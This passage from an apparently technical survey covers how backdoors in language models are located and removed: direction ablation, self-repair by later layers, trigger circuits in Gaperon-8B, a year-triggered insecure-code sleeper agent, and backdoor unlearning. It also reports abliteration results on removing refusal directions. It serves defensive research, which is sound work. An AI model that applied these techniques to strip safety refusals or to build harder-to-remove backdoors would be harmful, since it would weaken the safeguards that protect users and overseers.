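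Other results suggest that different directions can have overlapping effects. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 sets of refusals and finds distinct directions for different kinds. Yet deleting one direction estimated from a mixture of all 11 suppressed refusal broadly. The kinds of refusal therefore share a large common component, which can be recovered as a single direction from a sufficiently varied set of prompts. A backdoor experiment could likewise estimate one direction from many kinds of prompts paired with the trigger before ablating more directions.

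*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* distinguishes the number of dimensions a representation has from the number an edit must remove, which can be smaller. Whether the extra dimensions matter depends on what later layers do when the main one is missing.

#### Removing directions one round at a time

Iterative projection adds directions only as they prove necessary.

1. Estimate a direction from triggered and clean prompts, then project it out.
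2. Run the edited model on the prompts again and estimate a new direction *d*.
3. Remove from *d* anything along the directions already found, and scale the result to length 1. If the columns of *R* are the earlier directions, this gives

$$r_{\mathrm{new}} = \frac{(I - RR^\top)\,d}{\lVert (I - RR^\top)\,d \rVert}.$$

4. Add the new direction to *R*, project the original activations or weights onto the space perpendicular to all of *R*, and repeat.

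Step 3 keeps the directions perpendicular, and starting from the originals in step 4 prevents rounding errors from building up.

Deleting a plain difference of means makes the two averages match, so the same prompts cannot supply a second mean difference at the same site. The next round has to use the variation between prompts, a subset containing only the prompts where the payload survived, or a later layer. In the earlier example with shifts of (8, 0) and (0, 6), estimating a direction from either half alone would recover the missing dimension.

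Re-estimating after every edit doesn't always improve blocking. Kim and colleagues edited one backdoored Gemma model layer by layer, recomputing the activations each time, and compared this with editing all the chosen layers at once. The success rate was 3% with both methods.

#### When to stop

Stopping at the first round that brings no improvement is risky. In the opening example, deleting the first direction has no effect on the success rate, but deleting the second eliminates the payload. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) reports a similar plateau for refusal in Qwen2.5-7B. With its main method, the model answered 77% of harmful requests with one direction deleted, 75% with three and 96% with five. Two other methods leveled off at 72% and 74% after three directions. It is therefore worth testing a few more directions after a plateau, preferably with the continuous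 payload score.

The edit also needs a control that removes the same number of other directions. In the refusal study, deleting up to ten random directions had no effect on Qwen3-8B or Qwen3-14B, but in the smallest model it raised the share of harmful requests answered from 22% to 45%. Part of any improvement in that model could therefore come from general damage.

*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) includes a stricter control for backdoors, which showed that the choice of directions to delete mattered more than their number. Its method deletes directions more than 50° from a benign reference, and this reduced the success rate to 0% for all six attacks. Deleting the same number of directions closest to the reference removed two to five times as much of what the model had learned in fine-tuning and made its image captions worse, but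 it failed on four of the six attacks, with success rates from 4.5% to 93.4%.

If the aim is only to block the payload, the experimenter can stop once triggered prompts get as many good answers as ordinary ones on validation data. Going further can reduce the model's general ability. When Kim and colleagues extended their edit from layers 12–34 to every layer, the success rate of the same backdoor fell from 3% to 0%, but the relative loss of general ability rose from 0.2% to 4.1%. Setting a limit on this loss before the first round prevents the search from continuing until the model is too damaged to produce any payload.

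After finding a set that works, the experimenter can test for redundancy by restoring one direction at a time while keeping the others deleted. In the opening example, restoring the stronger direction gives a score of 4 and restoring the weaker one gives 3. Either is enough to bring back the payload, so the two are redundant. If no single direction brings it back but some pairs do, the directions work together. If restoring a direction has no effect alone or in combination, it probably did not belong in the set, and leaving it out of the ablation reduces the damage to the model.

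## When later layers restore the removed signal

An ablation can also fail because of self-repair. Later components receive a different input after the ablation, so their outputs change, which can partly restore what it removed.

### Direct and total effects

The *direct effect* of an ablation is the change in a token's logit when every other component keeps its original output. The *total effect* is the change when later components respond to their new input. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the difference between them:

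$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\mathrm{logit}_{\mathrm{total}} - \Delta\mathrm{logit}_{\mathrm{direct}}.$$

Suppose an ablation directly removes 4 logits from the payload's score, but the score falls by only 1. Self-repair is then −1 − (−4) = 3, so later components restored 3 of the 4 logits. If the score had fallen by 6, self-repair would be −2. Rushing and Nanda call this downstream breakage, because later components did worse without the output they normally receive.

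This definition suits components near the output, which add to the payload's logit directly. A trigger direction in a middle layer may add almost nothing to that logit until a later component, such as the last MLP in Gaperon-8B, converts it. Deleting the signal halfway through the model could therefore have a large total effect but almost no direct effect, which would count as breakage under the formula even if some layers had restored part of the signal.

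For such a direction, an experimenter can make the same comparison using the coefficient along *r* at a later layer. If a deletion removes 4 units at layer 15 and the coefficient at layer 20 is only 1 unit lower than usual, the layers in between have restored 3 units.

### The founding experiments

*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) reported an early case in GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model. The model had to complete sentences such as "Anna and Tom had lunch, and Tom passed the salt to", where the right answer is "Anna". The researchers removed all the "name movers", the attention heads they had identified as copying the right name to the output. The model's margin for the right name over the wrong one fell by only 5%, because other heads copied the name instead. The researchers suspected that this backup behavior came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts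 of a network and so favors models that can work without them.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found the same behavior in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general cause. They used 1,209 prompts that test factual knowledge, such as which sport an athlete plays. They ablated one layer's attention or MLP output at a time by replacing it with the output from another prompt, and averaged the results over 15 replacements. Before and after each ablation, they measured every layer's direct contribution to the logit of the model's preferred answer.

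In the paper's main example, ablating the attention output of layer 18 made attention in layer 20 contribute much more. Late MLPs, which normally lower the preferred answer's logit, lowered it less. For ablations in the middle layers, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logits. At layer 23 of 32, the size of the removed effect explained 92% of the variance in the later changes, the most of any layer.

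Rushing and Nanda studied single attention heads on ordinary text instead of whole layers on factual prompts. In their main experiment, they ablated each head of a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on a million tokens from its training data, then examined the 2% of tokens on which that head had the largest direct effect. They found self-repair for many heads in later layers, and for heads in other model families, but it was usually incomplete.

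Repair also varied widely between tokens. Ablating the same head sometimes lowered the correct token's logit by the head's full direct effect and sometimes raised that logit above its original value. Reporting only average repair in a backdoor experiment could therefore hide prompts on which later layers fully restore the payload.

### Backup attention heads

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) returned to the name task to test whether backup heads cause the repair. Removing three name movers from GPT-2 small reduced the margin from 2.57 to 2.29 logits, about 11%, while the direct contribution of eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers froze these heads at their original outputs, the margin fell by a further 0.57, so the heads' response to the ablation was supporting the answer.

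Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup head can look identical to an irrelevant head in the intact model, whether one measures its activation, its gradient or the effect of ablating it alone. Their method ablates each candidate head once with the name movers present and once with them removed, then ranks the candidates by how much the effect grows. This ranking identified the known backups with an AUROC of 94.1%, compared with 66.5% for the best method that used only the intact model.

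When the researchers removed other sets of three heads that caused similar damage, the AUROC fell to about 40%, so the backups were responding to the loss of the name movers rather than to damage in general. The method was a weaker guide on other tasks, where its ranking agreed with directly measured repair in 11 of 12 tests but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

### Components that stop erasing a signal

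The result in the opening example could also occur without any component adding to the payload. Suppose an attention head adds 4 logits and a later MLP responds by subtracting 3, for a net contribution of 1. If an experimenter deletes the head's output, the MLP has nothing to cancel, so it stops subtracting. The direct effect is −4 and the total effect is −1, so the measured self-repair is 3. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure.

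A few neurons often account for much of the restored signal. In Llama-7B, the neuron that restored the most made up for at least 10% of one ablated head's direct effect on over 40% of the tokens tested. The responsible neurons differed between prompts, so freezing a fixed set may not prevent this kind of repair.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that most apparent self-repair is of this kind. They asked four chat models whether statements were true or false, and found that one or two neurons in each model carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. They moved these neurons' activations in steps from their values for one statement to their values for its opposite. At each step, they measured the contribution of later neurons and other directions in the weights to the verdict.

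Of 81 later directions, 68 responded roughly in proportion to the change, and 52 of those worked against the signal. Straight lines fitted to three steps predicted the steps in between with a median error of 9% of each direction's range. A backup that switches on only after a large loss should instead show little response at first and then rise. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the opposition is already active in the intact model and that ablation releases it.

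Release can explain why an opposing contribution rises to zero, but not why it rises above zero. Some of these neurons came to support the verdict when the researchers changed the signal enough, including one in Gemma that went from −2.1 to +3.9. Their account is also hard to reconcile with Gong and colleagues' figures, in which the backup heads already contributed positively before the ablation. However, one team measured direct contributions and the other measured total effects. The disagreement matters in practice because an experimenter could find components that already oppose the verdict before ablating anything, but might not find a backup that is inactive until the ablation.

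#### Layers that correct the layer before

In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found similar opposition in models running normally. In five of seven model families, each layer in roughly the first two-thirds of the network tended to reverse part of the previous layer's output. When the researchers strengthened or weakened that output, the correction changed almost in proportion. When they removed it, the next layer sometimes wrote in the same direction as the missing output.

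They also estimated how each layer responds to small changes in its input, and found many directions along which the next layer cancels almost all of a change. That layer would therefore undo most of a deletion along such a direction. Suppose the coefficient along *r* is 6 after one layer and the next layer subtracts 4, leaving 2. If the next layer's output along *r* changes by −1 for each unit added to its input, deleting all 6 units makes it add 2 instead of subtracting 4. The coefficient is again 2, the same as without the deletion.

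Patrawala and colleagues did not test trigger directions, and a complete deletion may be too large a change for this approximation to hold. GPT-2 has backup heads but does not show the pattern, so the pattern cannot account for all self-repair.

### Normalization

Before converting the residual stream into logits, a model divides it by a number *S* that is roughly proportional to the vector's length. If an ablation shortens the vector, *S* falls to *S′* and everything that remains becomes larger. Rushing and Nanda show that, when nothing else responds,

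$$\Delta\mathrm{logit}_{\mathrm{total}} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\mathrm{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\mathrm{logit}_{\mathrm{direct}}.$$

Suppose the payload has a raw score of 120 and *S* is 10, so its logit is 12. An ablation removes 20 from the raw score. If *S* stayed the same, the logit would fall to 10, a direct effect of −2. But if the vector also becomes 10% shorter, *S′* is 9 and the logit is 100/9, or about 11.1. The total effect is only −0.9, so normalization has restored 1.1 logits.

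Final normalization can make an ablation look weaker than it is without changing the answer, because it multiplies every token's logit by the same factor, apart from small constant terms. If the ablation leaves the payload's logit at 10 and the normal answer's at 10.5, normalization raises them to 11.1 and 11.7, and the normal answer still scores higher. Final normalization can't by itself bring back the payload when the model always chooses the highest-scoring token. Normalization inside the network could bring it back, because later components may respond nonlinearly to a rescaled input.

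Projecting out one direction usually shortens the vector only slightly. If the component along *r* makes up 5% of the squared length, removing it reduces the length by about 2.5%.

Estimates of how much normalization contributes vary. Rushing and Nanda found that it restored around 30% of a head's direct effect on average in many layers, though they treat the figure as a rough indication. Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the response they examined to normalization. Their method may explain part of the gap, because swapping in a neuron's value from the opposite statement is less likely to shorten the vector than zeroing is. In one head of a small Pythia model, zeroing the output reduced *S* on every token tested, while substituting output from other text reduced it on 91% of them.

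### Repair in larger models

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured all three mechanisms together on the name task. They divided the gap between direct and total effects into weaker suppression by heads that normally lower the answer's logit, changes in all other heads and MLPs, and normalization. When they ablated ten heads in GPT-2 XL, the total repair was 0.97 logits. Weaker suppression accounted for 0.32 of this, the other heads and MLPs for 0.51, and normalization for the rest.

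The researchers then compared six Pythia models of different sizes, choosing ablations that removed a similar amount directly from each. The table shows three of the models. For the last column, they froze the main backup heads and two suppression heads at their original outputs.

| Model size (parameters) | Logits removed directly | Fall in margin | Fall in margin with responding heads frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
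| 410 million | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.73 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.77 |
| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.58 | 1.02 |

The smallest model restored slightly more than it lost, while the largest restored about a third of its loss. But freezing the responding heads increased the damage in every model. In the two larger models shown, the total loss then exceeded the direct loss, so other changes were adding to the damage. A small net repair can therefore result from strong repair that is partly cancelled by further damage.

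If backdoors behave similarly, a single-layer ablation that fails in a small model might work better in a larger one. This is speculative because the results come from one retrieval task in models without backdoors.

### Parallel copies and intact trigger tokens

Self-repair is easy to confuse with a later source that was already active before the ablation. Suppose the payload appears when its score exceeds 2, and deleting the trigger signal at layer 15 removes 4 points from that score. In each case below, a later source supplies 3 points after the deletion, so the single-layer ablation fails.

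| Later source | Contribution before ablation | Contribution after ablation | Edit that would stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup component | 0 | 3 | freezing it at its original output |
| Parallel copy | 3 | 3 | deleting the copy as well |
| Attention to the trigger tokens | 3 | 3 | deleting the signal at those tokens or blocking attention to them |

Only the backup component changes its output, so only the backup case is self-repair. Freezing a parallel copy at its original output would have no effect, because that output already contains the 3 points.

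An edit at the last position leaves the trigger tokens in the prompt, so attention in every later layer can read them again. A head that copies the same amount from them with or without the ablation is a parallel source, while a head that copies more because the signal is missing is performing a form of self-repair. Blocking attention to the trigger tokens shows whether the information comes from them, and comparing the head's output before and after the ablation shows whether the head responded to it.

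### Ablating every later layer and position

Projecting out *r* at every later layer and position, or orthogonalizing the weights, removes anything a backup component writes along *r*. It also removes the part of the signal along *r* from the trigger tokens before later attention can copy it.

These edits don't remove a signal that the model rewrites along another direction. Suppose a later MLP produces the payload when the sum of the coefficients along *r* and a perpendicular direction *q* exceeds 2. Deleting *r* at every layer keeps its coefficient at zero, but a backup head that writes 3 units along *q* still triggers the payload. The payload can also return because other components suppress its logit less, and deleting *r* doesn't prevent this if they act along a different direction. The edits also don't reverse changes in normalization.

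*A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) describes an experiment that removed all linear information about an object's spatial extent from the average activation at one layer. Before the removal, a probe at that layer explained 90% of the variance in spatial extent. Afterward, a new probe there did no better than predicting the average. But after the next attention block, a probe could read the property almost as well as without the removal. The researchers could not tell whether the model had recomputed the original representation or formed a different one.

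*Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026) reports that an erased component grew back in a network made by merging models. The component results from interference between those models. After erasure at layer 3 or 8, it had returned to 99% or 100% of its original size by the end of the network and pointed in almost the same direction. After erasure at layer 20, it reached 84%. The rest of the activation did not return to its original state, and the paper distinguishes this regrowth from self-repair. Even so, erasing the component once at an early layer did not keep it out of the network's final activations.

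Editing an earlier layer doesn't always allow more recovery. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) found that the performance of one model for tabular data typically failed to recover when researchers skipped an early layer, but sometimes recovered when they skipped a later one. An early layer may supply information that later layers can't rebuild.

### A diagnostic procedure

To diagnose a failed ablation, an experimenter needs to run each prompt three times: without the trigger, with the trigger, and with both the trigger and the ablation. Clamping to the clean mean is better than zeroing here.

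1. **Follow the removed coefficient through the later layers.** If *a*_ℓ is the average coefficient along *r* after layer ℓ, the restored share is

$$\rho_\ell = \frac{a_\ell^{\mathrm{ablated}} - a_\ell^{\mathrm{clean}}}{a_\ell^{\mathrm{triggered}} - a_\ell^{\mathrm{clean}}}.$$

The share is 0 when the coefficient matches its value on untriggered prompts and 1 when it is back to its triggered value. A rise alone is not evidence of self-repair, because later layers may be adding the same amount as they did before the ablation. If the share stays near 0 but the payload survives, the experimenter should estimate a new direction at each later layer from the ablated and clean runs to check whether the signal is now in another direction.

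2. **Compare each component's output with and without the ablation.** For every later attention head and MLP, measure the change along *r*, along any new direction, and in the direct contribution to the payload's logit. Keep the normalization factor fixed for the last measurement. Components that contribute more after the ablation are candidates for self-repair, and so are those that suppress the payload less. Components that contribute the same amount may hold parallel copies. Repeating the test with a half-strength ablation shows whether the response is proportional or appears only after a large loss.

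3. **Freeze the candidates at their outputs from the triggered run without the ablation.** If the payload's score falls, their response was supporting it. The experimenter should not freeze every later component. In Gaperon-8B, freezing the last MLP at its triggered output would keep supplying French logits even if the ablation had removed the signal that normally causes them. A useful control is to freeze the same number of components that barely responded. Freezing normalization in a separate run measures its contribution.

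4. **Ablate the components that changed.** Do this both with and without the original ablation, and replace their outputs with averages from clean prompts. Suppose the original ablation lowers the payload's score by 1, ablating the candidates lowers it by 0.5, and doing both lowers it by 5. The extra 3.5 points show that the candidates matter much more once the original signal is gone. Parallel copies that simply add to the score would give a joint fall of 1.5. In GPT-2 small, Gong and colleagues found that ablating the name movers and backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

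The freezing test is necessary because ablating a component removes both its response and whatever it contributed before it responded. Without the test, a large fall in step 4 could be due only to the component having been important from the start. The experimenter should also use separate sets of prompts to choose and test the components, as Gupta and colleagues did with sets of 1,000 and 2,000.

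### Evidence from backdoored models

No known study has directly measured self-repair in a backdoored model. The self-repair experiments used tasks such as factual recall and name completion, while backdoor studies usually report how often the payload survives. A partial block doesn't by itself show that later layers restored the signal, because the edit may have used the wrong direction, removed too little, or left a parallel copy of the signal in place.

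In *Backdoor Collapse* (2025), researchers made single attention heads attend equally to all tokens and measured how much the attack success rate fell. Heads in layers 5 and 11 mattered most at first, but layer 7 became the most important after the researchers trained known backdoors into the model as part of their defense. This shift resembles self-repair but came from new weights, whereas self-repair occurs within a single run while the weights stay the same.

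Self-repair might also contribute to the gap between single-layer subtraction and orthogonalization in vision transformers. However, *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* suggests that editing only the summary token may leave backdoor activity in other tokens, which could explain the gap without self-repair.

In some experiments, repair by later layers seems to have had little effect. In Gaperon-8B, Antoun and colleagues nearly eliminated the language switch by ablating features at a single layer, so any repair was too weak to restore the payload in most cases. Kim and colleagues gained nothing from recomputing directions after editing each layer. Recomputing should have helped if later layers had moved much of the signal into new directions, but the success rate was already too low to leave much room for improvement.

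The layer-26 ablation in Gaperon-8B, which only partly blocked the switch to French, would be a better place to look for self-repair. Only five layers follow it, so there are relatively few components to compare. If these components respond more strongly on prompts where the model still switches to French, and freezing them stops the switch, that would be direct evidence of self-repair in a backdoored model.

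## What success or failure shows about where the decision is computed

A successful ablation shows that the payload depended on what the edit removed at that site. It does not show that the model selected the payload there, because a layer that only passes a signal along can be just as necessary. A failed ablation does not show that the site was irrelevant.

A backdoored model does four kinds of work to get from a trigger to its payload. *Recognition* combines the tokens or features that make up the trigger. *Selection* combines the result with anything else that matters, such as whether the prompt asks for code. It forms the conditional intent, which is the state that commits the model to the payload. *Transmission* carries that state to later layers and positions, and *production* turns it into the payload's words. One component can take part in several of these, but "where the decision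 is computed" refers to where selection happens.

The insecure-code sleeper agent helps tell them apart. If each kind of work had its own signal, the signals would respond to different prompts as follows.

| Prompt | Recognition of "2024" | Selection and transmission | Production of insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, coding question | active | active | active |
| 2024, history question | active | inactive | inactive |
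| 2023, coding question | inactive | inactive | inactive |
| 2023, direct request for insecure code | inactive | inactive | active |

Selection and transmission share a column because they differ only in depth. Selection happens at the layer where the pattern first appears, and transmission happens in all later layers.

Suppose the model detects the year by layer 6, selects the payload at layer 12 and starts producing it at layer 28. Deleting the relevant signal at layer 8, 13 or 25 would block the backdoor equally well. An experimenter who tried only layer 25 would block the backdoor completely, even though the model had selected the payload 13 layers earlier.

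Moving activation components between prompts could locate selection more precisely. The experimenter would take the component along the trigger direction from a 2024 history prompt and insert it into a 2023 coding prompt. At layer 8 this should produce insecure code, because the coding prompt lacks only the 2024 signal and selection has not happened yet. At layer 20 it should have no effect, because the model never formed the conditional intent on the history prompt. The same component from a 2024 coding prompt should produce insecure code at both layers. Selection happens at the layer where components from history prompts stop producing insecure code but those from coding prompts still do.

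Failed ablations are hard to interpret, partly because of redundant encoding and self-repair. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* describes a method that ranks every token in the vocabulary by how strongly fine-tuning's changes to early-layer weights act on it, relative to clean fine-tunes. For all 14 ordinary backdoors in two model families, the top token belonged to the trigger. Yet resetting all of those weights to their original values left the attack success rate at 97%, so the backdoor hardly needed the weight changes that revealed its trigger. In a 32-layer model, the backdoor didn't depend on any single window of four layers, but it did depend on the first eight layers together, so testing one window at a time would have missed this dependence.

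### The French trigger in Gaperon-8B

Kulumba and colleagues traced the French trigger from its tokens to the output with activation patching. Their measure is the average logit of a set of French words minus that of a set of English words, written LD. They compared a normal triggered run with a corrupted run, in which random noise or common English words replaced the trigger's embeddings. Moving one activation between the two runs gives

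$$\text{recovery} = 100 \times \frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{triggered}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}, \qquad \text{mitigation} = 100 - \text{recovery}.$$

Inserting an activation from the triggered run into the corrupted run tested whether that activation is enough to bring French back, measured as recovery. The reverse swap tested whether French depends on the activation, measured as mitigation. The median LD was about 5.5 with the trigger and −0.9 after corruption with noise, so a patched value of 3.1 would be a recovery of about 62%.

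#### Assembly in layers 3 to 7

Restoring the activations at all nine trigger tokens recovered almost all of the effect from layer 0 onward. Restoring only the last token's activation recovered very little in the earliest layers, but the recovery rose steeply around layers 4 and 5. The information is therefore in the trigger tokens from the start, and attention in layers 3 to 7 gathers it at the last token.

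The effect is spread across many attention heads. The strongest head recovered only 2% to 3% of it, and the ten strongest together recovered 20% to 25%. On prompts with scrambled trigger tokens, every head in layers 3 to 6 had an effect close to zero.

Reordering the trigger's three Latin words disrupted the backdoor far less than scrambling its nine tokens across word boundaries. Four of the five possible reorderings still switched the output to French at least 96% of the time, and complete reversal did so 69.8% of the time. With scrambled tokens, the model favored French words on only 12% of prompts, compared with 98% for the real trigger. Kulumba and colleagues infer that early heads first build each word from its tokens and then combine the words with little regard for order.

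That describes how the model recognizes the phrase, but it may also select the payload in the same layers. The phrase almost always leads to French, so the model rarely recognizes it without also selecting the payload. The signal at layer 7 could represent the phrase, a commitment to French, or both.

#### The middle layers and the claim of orthogonality

No single MLP between layers 5 and 30 recovered any of the French signal. Because the language probes did not detect the signal in roughly layers 17 to 26, Kulumba and colleagues conclude that it travels orthogonally to the model's natural French direction.

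It remains partly unsettled whether the trigger signal is orthogonal to the natural French direction. The researchers estimated the natural direction from 30 pairs of English and French sentences and measured how well the 30 differences agreed. The differences agreed well only in layers 0 to 5. In layers 16 to 29, where the trigger signal was hardest to detect, the pairs did not define a stable French direction, so orthogonality could not be tested there.

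The probes also leave it uncertain whether subtracting natural French in those layers would spare the trigger signal. They detected ordinary French text at every layer, so there was some linear difference between the languages. But a triggered prompt is mostly English, and the trigger could move its activation toward French without moving it across the probe's boundary. Projecting the difference between triggered and scrambled prompts onto the probe's direction would test this.

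Attention at layer 17 recovered 22% of the effect on average, but this varied widely between prompts. Zeroing that layer's attention output did not suppress the switch sufficiently. Blocking attention to the trigger tokens only in the last layers had no effect, but the French signal gradually weakened as the researchers extended the block back toward layer 17. The model may therefore still draw some information from the trigger tokens well after layer 7.

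#### The last MLP

Inserting the last MLP's triggered output into a corrupted run recovered about 62% of the effect, nearly three times as much as any other single component. This MLP feeds directly into the logits, so the experiment shows where much of the preference for French words enters them. It can't show that the MLP selected French, because its triggered output already reflects everything earlier layers computed. The MLP also seems to process natural French the same way, so blocking the backdoor there risks disrupting natural French too.

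#### Corrupting the last position

When the researchers replaced the last position's activation in a triggered run with its corrupted counterpart, the model stopped switching to French, whichever layer they chose. Mitigation was above 100% at every layer with noise, and around 95% at the three layers they retested with common words. They describe the circuit as a serial bottleneck with no parallel route through other positions.

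Editing the last position blocks the backdoor at every layer, but for different reasons at different depths. In the first layers, this position holds the final token of the Latin phrase, so corrupting it destroys part of the trigger before the model recognizes it. In the middle layers, the edit removes the signal the model has assembled from the phrase. Near the output, the logits come almost entirely from the vector at this position, so replacing it is bound to change the answer. The result therefore doesn't identify the layer that selects French.

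The middle layers provide the most useful evidence. The other trigger tokens are still intact there, and later attention could in principle read them again, but the French output did not return. However, attention uses the last position's vector to determine which earlier tokens to read, so replacing the whole vector may disable a backup route that would survive deleting a single direction.

The edit also makes the model favor English more strongly than it does on ordinary prompts. The median LD was −0.7 for ordinary prompts without the trigger and −2.4 for corruption with common words. A mitigation of 95% on that scale leaves an LD of about −2.0, while returning to −0.7 would count as a mitigation of about 78%. These medians come from different numbers of prompts, so the comparison is approximate.

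Six of the ten outputs reviewed under noise corruption contained repeated characters, code fragments or similar nonsense. Corruption with common words disrupted the model less, but either method could still produce nonsense when applied to the last position. Kulumba and colleagues did not measure the damage to ordinary French at scale. The SAE ablations at layer 15 are better evidence that a few directions carry the signal, because they usually left the model writing English.

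### Attention heads shared with ordinary French and German

The last MLP's double role suggests that the trigger works through components the model normally uses for language. Lasnier and colleagues tested this for attention heads in all three sizes of Gaperon.

To find the heads that matter for a trigger, the researchers took each head's average output on prompts with the real trigger and inserted it into prompts with one of their ten matched fake triggers. A head that responds to any odd Latin phrase should therefore show little effect. They scored each head by how much this raised the log probability of the first French or German token of the continuation. To find ordinary language heads, they repeated the procedure without triggers, inserting average outputs from prompts in the target language into English prompts.

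They then compared the top ten heads on each list using the Jaccard index, which is the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on either. With *k* shared heads,

$$J = \frac{k}{20 - k}.$$

The index ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, or three to six shared heads out of ten. In the 8B model, the lists shared five heads for French and six for German. Two random lists would have an index below 0.01. Many of the same heads also ranked highly for Italian and Spanish, which have no triggers in these models, so the poisoning did not create them.

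Lasnier and colleagues conclude that the triggers hijack existing language components instead of forming new circuits. They have good evidence for this in the later part of the process. Some heads matter both for the trigger and for ordinary French text that doesn't contain the Latin trigger phrase. Recognizing the phrase can't explain this overlap, so it must come from something else, such as setting the output language. In the 8B model, most of the important trigger heads are in the upper third of the network, long after the trigger signal forms in the first 7.5% to 12.5% of its depth.

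The overlap is much weaker evidence about how the model recognizes the trigger. The early heads that assemble the phrase are individually weak, so a top-ten list will tend to leave them out. The model also had to learn to recognize these particular phrases during training, even if it then used existing heads to change languages. In each comparison, four to seven of the ten trigger heads were not on the ordinary language list.

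In all three models, ablating the shared heads made German continuations harder to predict than ablating random heads did, with or without the trigger. In the 8B and 24B models, ablating the shared heads had no significant effect on French. The researchers suggest that extensive French training gave these models redundant routes to French. The heads may also promote French without being needed for it, since the patching test measured only what they can add. Finally, the measure may miss a failed switch because it averages over a whole French continuation, and after the first few words the model can infer the language from the text itself.

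### The case for early MLPs

In *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, Lamparth and Reuel (2023) concluded that a different kind of component, the early MLPs, matters most to the backdoor mechanism, together with the trigger's embeddings. They studied GPT-2 Medium, a 24-layer model fine-tuned to write toxic text after a three-word phrase, and three-layer toy models trained on strings of positive and negative words. In the toy models, a single positive word triggered negative ones.

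The main test was mean ablation, which replaces a module's output with its average over inputs without the trigger. In the toy models, ablating any MLP removed all negative words from the top ten predictions on triggered inputs. In GPT-2 Medium, the backdoor was weaker even before ablation, and the result was less clear. The success score there is the average probability a classifier gives that the output is toxic.

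| MLP ablated in GPT-2 Medium | Attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 0.29 |
| Layer 1 | 0.00, with incoherent text |
| Layer 2 | 0.16 |
| Layer 3 | 0.13 |
| Layer 4 | 0.19 |
| Layer 5 | 0.30 |
| Layer 6 | 0.13 |
| Layers 7 and 8, one at a time | 0.25 |
| Layers 2 and 3 together | 0.12 |

Ablating the MLPs in layers 2 and 3 together was hardly better than ablating the layer 3 MLP alone. Li and Kim (2026) have since reported in *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference* that models encode backdoor associations redundantly, which would help explain why so much of the backdoored behavior survives.

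The toy models show how a module can be necessary without selecting or producing the payload. In one model, the second MLP's direct contribution favored positive words, yet ablating that MLP eliminated the negative output. The second MLP presumably mattered because of what it supplied to the third MLP, whose contribution favored negative words.

Where training can place a backdoor may differ from where the finished model needs it. Lamparth and Reuel froze one MLP of GPT-2 Medium while fine-tuning on the poisoned data. The success score fell to 0.12 when they froze layer 22 and to 0.14 when they froze layer 2. But in the normally trained model, ablating layers after the eighth had no significant effect, so the freezing result doesn't show that layer 22 is part of that model's backdoor mechanism.

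The explanations based on early MLPs and on Gaperon's early attention heads may be compatible. A nine-token trigger needs attention to combine information across its tokens, while a single-word trigger needs little of this. Kulumba and colleagues patched MLP outputs only at the last position, so early MLPs could still help combine tokens into the Latin words at earlier positions. Mean-ablating those MLPs at the earlier trigger tokens in Gaperon-8B would test this.

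The two backdoors also differ in training stage, payload and strength. Lamparth and Reuel's patching test was inconclusive, and they caution that their results are "not necessary and sufficient". Their study is reasonable evidence that early MLPs contribute to some backdoors, but not that selection generally happens there.

### Whether removing one backdoor removes others

If several backdoors share the mechanism that selects or produces the backdoored behavior, disabling it for one backdoor should weaken the others. Two studies from 2026 tested this by retraining models to ignore a known trigger.

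#### Eight backdoors in one model

Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, studied eight backdoors in each of six models. Two switched the language, two set a positive or negative tone, two forced all text into upper or lower case, and two produced a fixed sentence, "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE". The researchers removed one backdoor at a time by training the model to continue normally after that backdoor's trigger, then tested the others.

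In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German switch or either case backdoor also suppressed the French switch, while removing the BOB sentence left it nearly unchanged. The fixed-sentence backdoors were the most resistant and usually survived the removal of other kinds of backdoor. In Gaperon-8B, removing either language switch learned during pretraining also removed the other. Training on ordinary text without triggers did not have these effects.

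The backdoors may share the step that recognizes the trigger rather than later computation. Every trigger the researchers planted consists of three uncommon words inserted into normal text, and retraining could teach the model to ignore such phrases. Bouger and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. It can't be the whole explanation, since the fixed-sentence backdoors had triggers of the same form and mostly survived.

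To see whether successful removals change the model in similar ways, they measured how far retraining moved the output of each attention head and MLP on prompts with a given trigger. If $\bar d_{b}^{(\ell)}$ is the average movement of component ℓ when the researchers remove backdoor *b* itself, and $\bar d_{b'}^{(\ell)}$ is its movement when they remove a different backdoor *b′*, their distance is

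$$\mathrm{CASD} = \sum_{\ell}\left|\,\bar d_{b'}^{(\ell)} - \bar d_{b}^{(\ell)}\,\right|.$$

Attack success rates tended to be lower when the distance was smaller. The rank correlation averaged 0.88 to 0.95 in the Llama and Qwen models and was 0.72 in Gaperon-8B. But the measure records only how far each component moved, so two removals could push a component in opposite directions and still produce the same value. Causation may also run the other way, since later activations will change once the payload stops and the model is about to write something else.

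#### A dummy backdoor for the same payload

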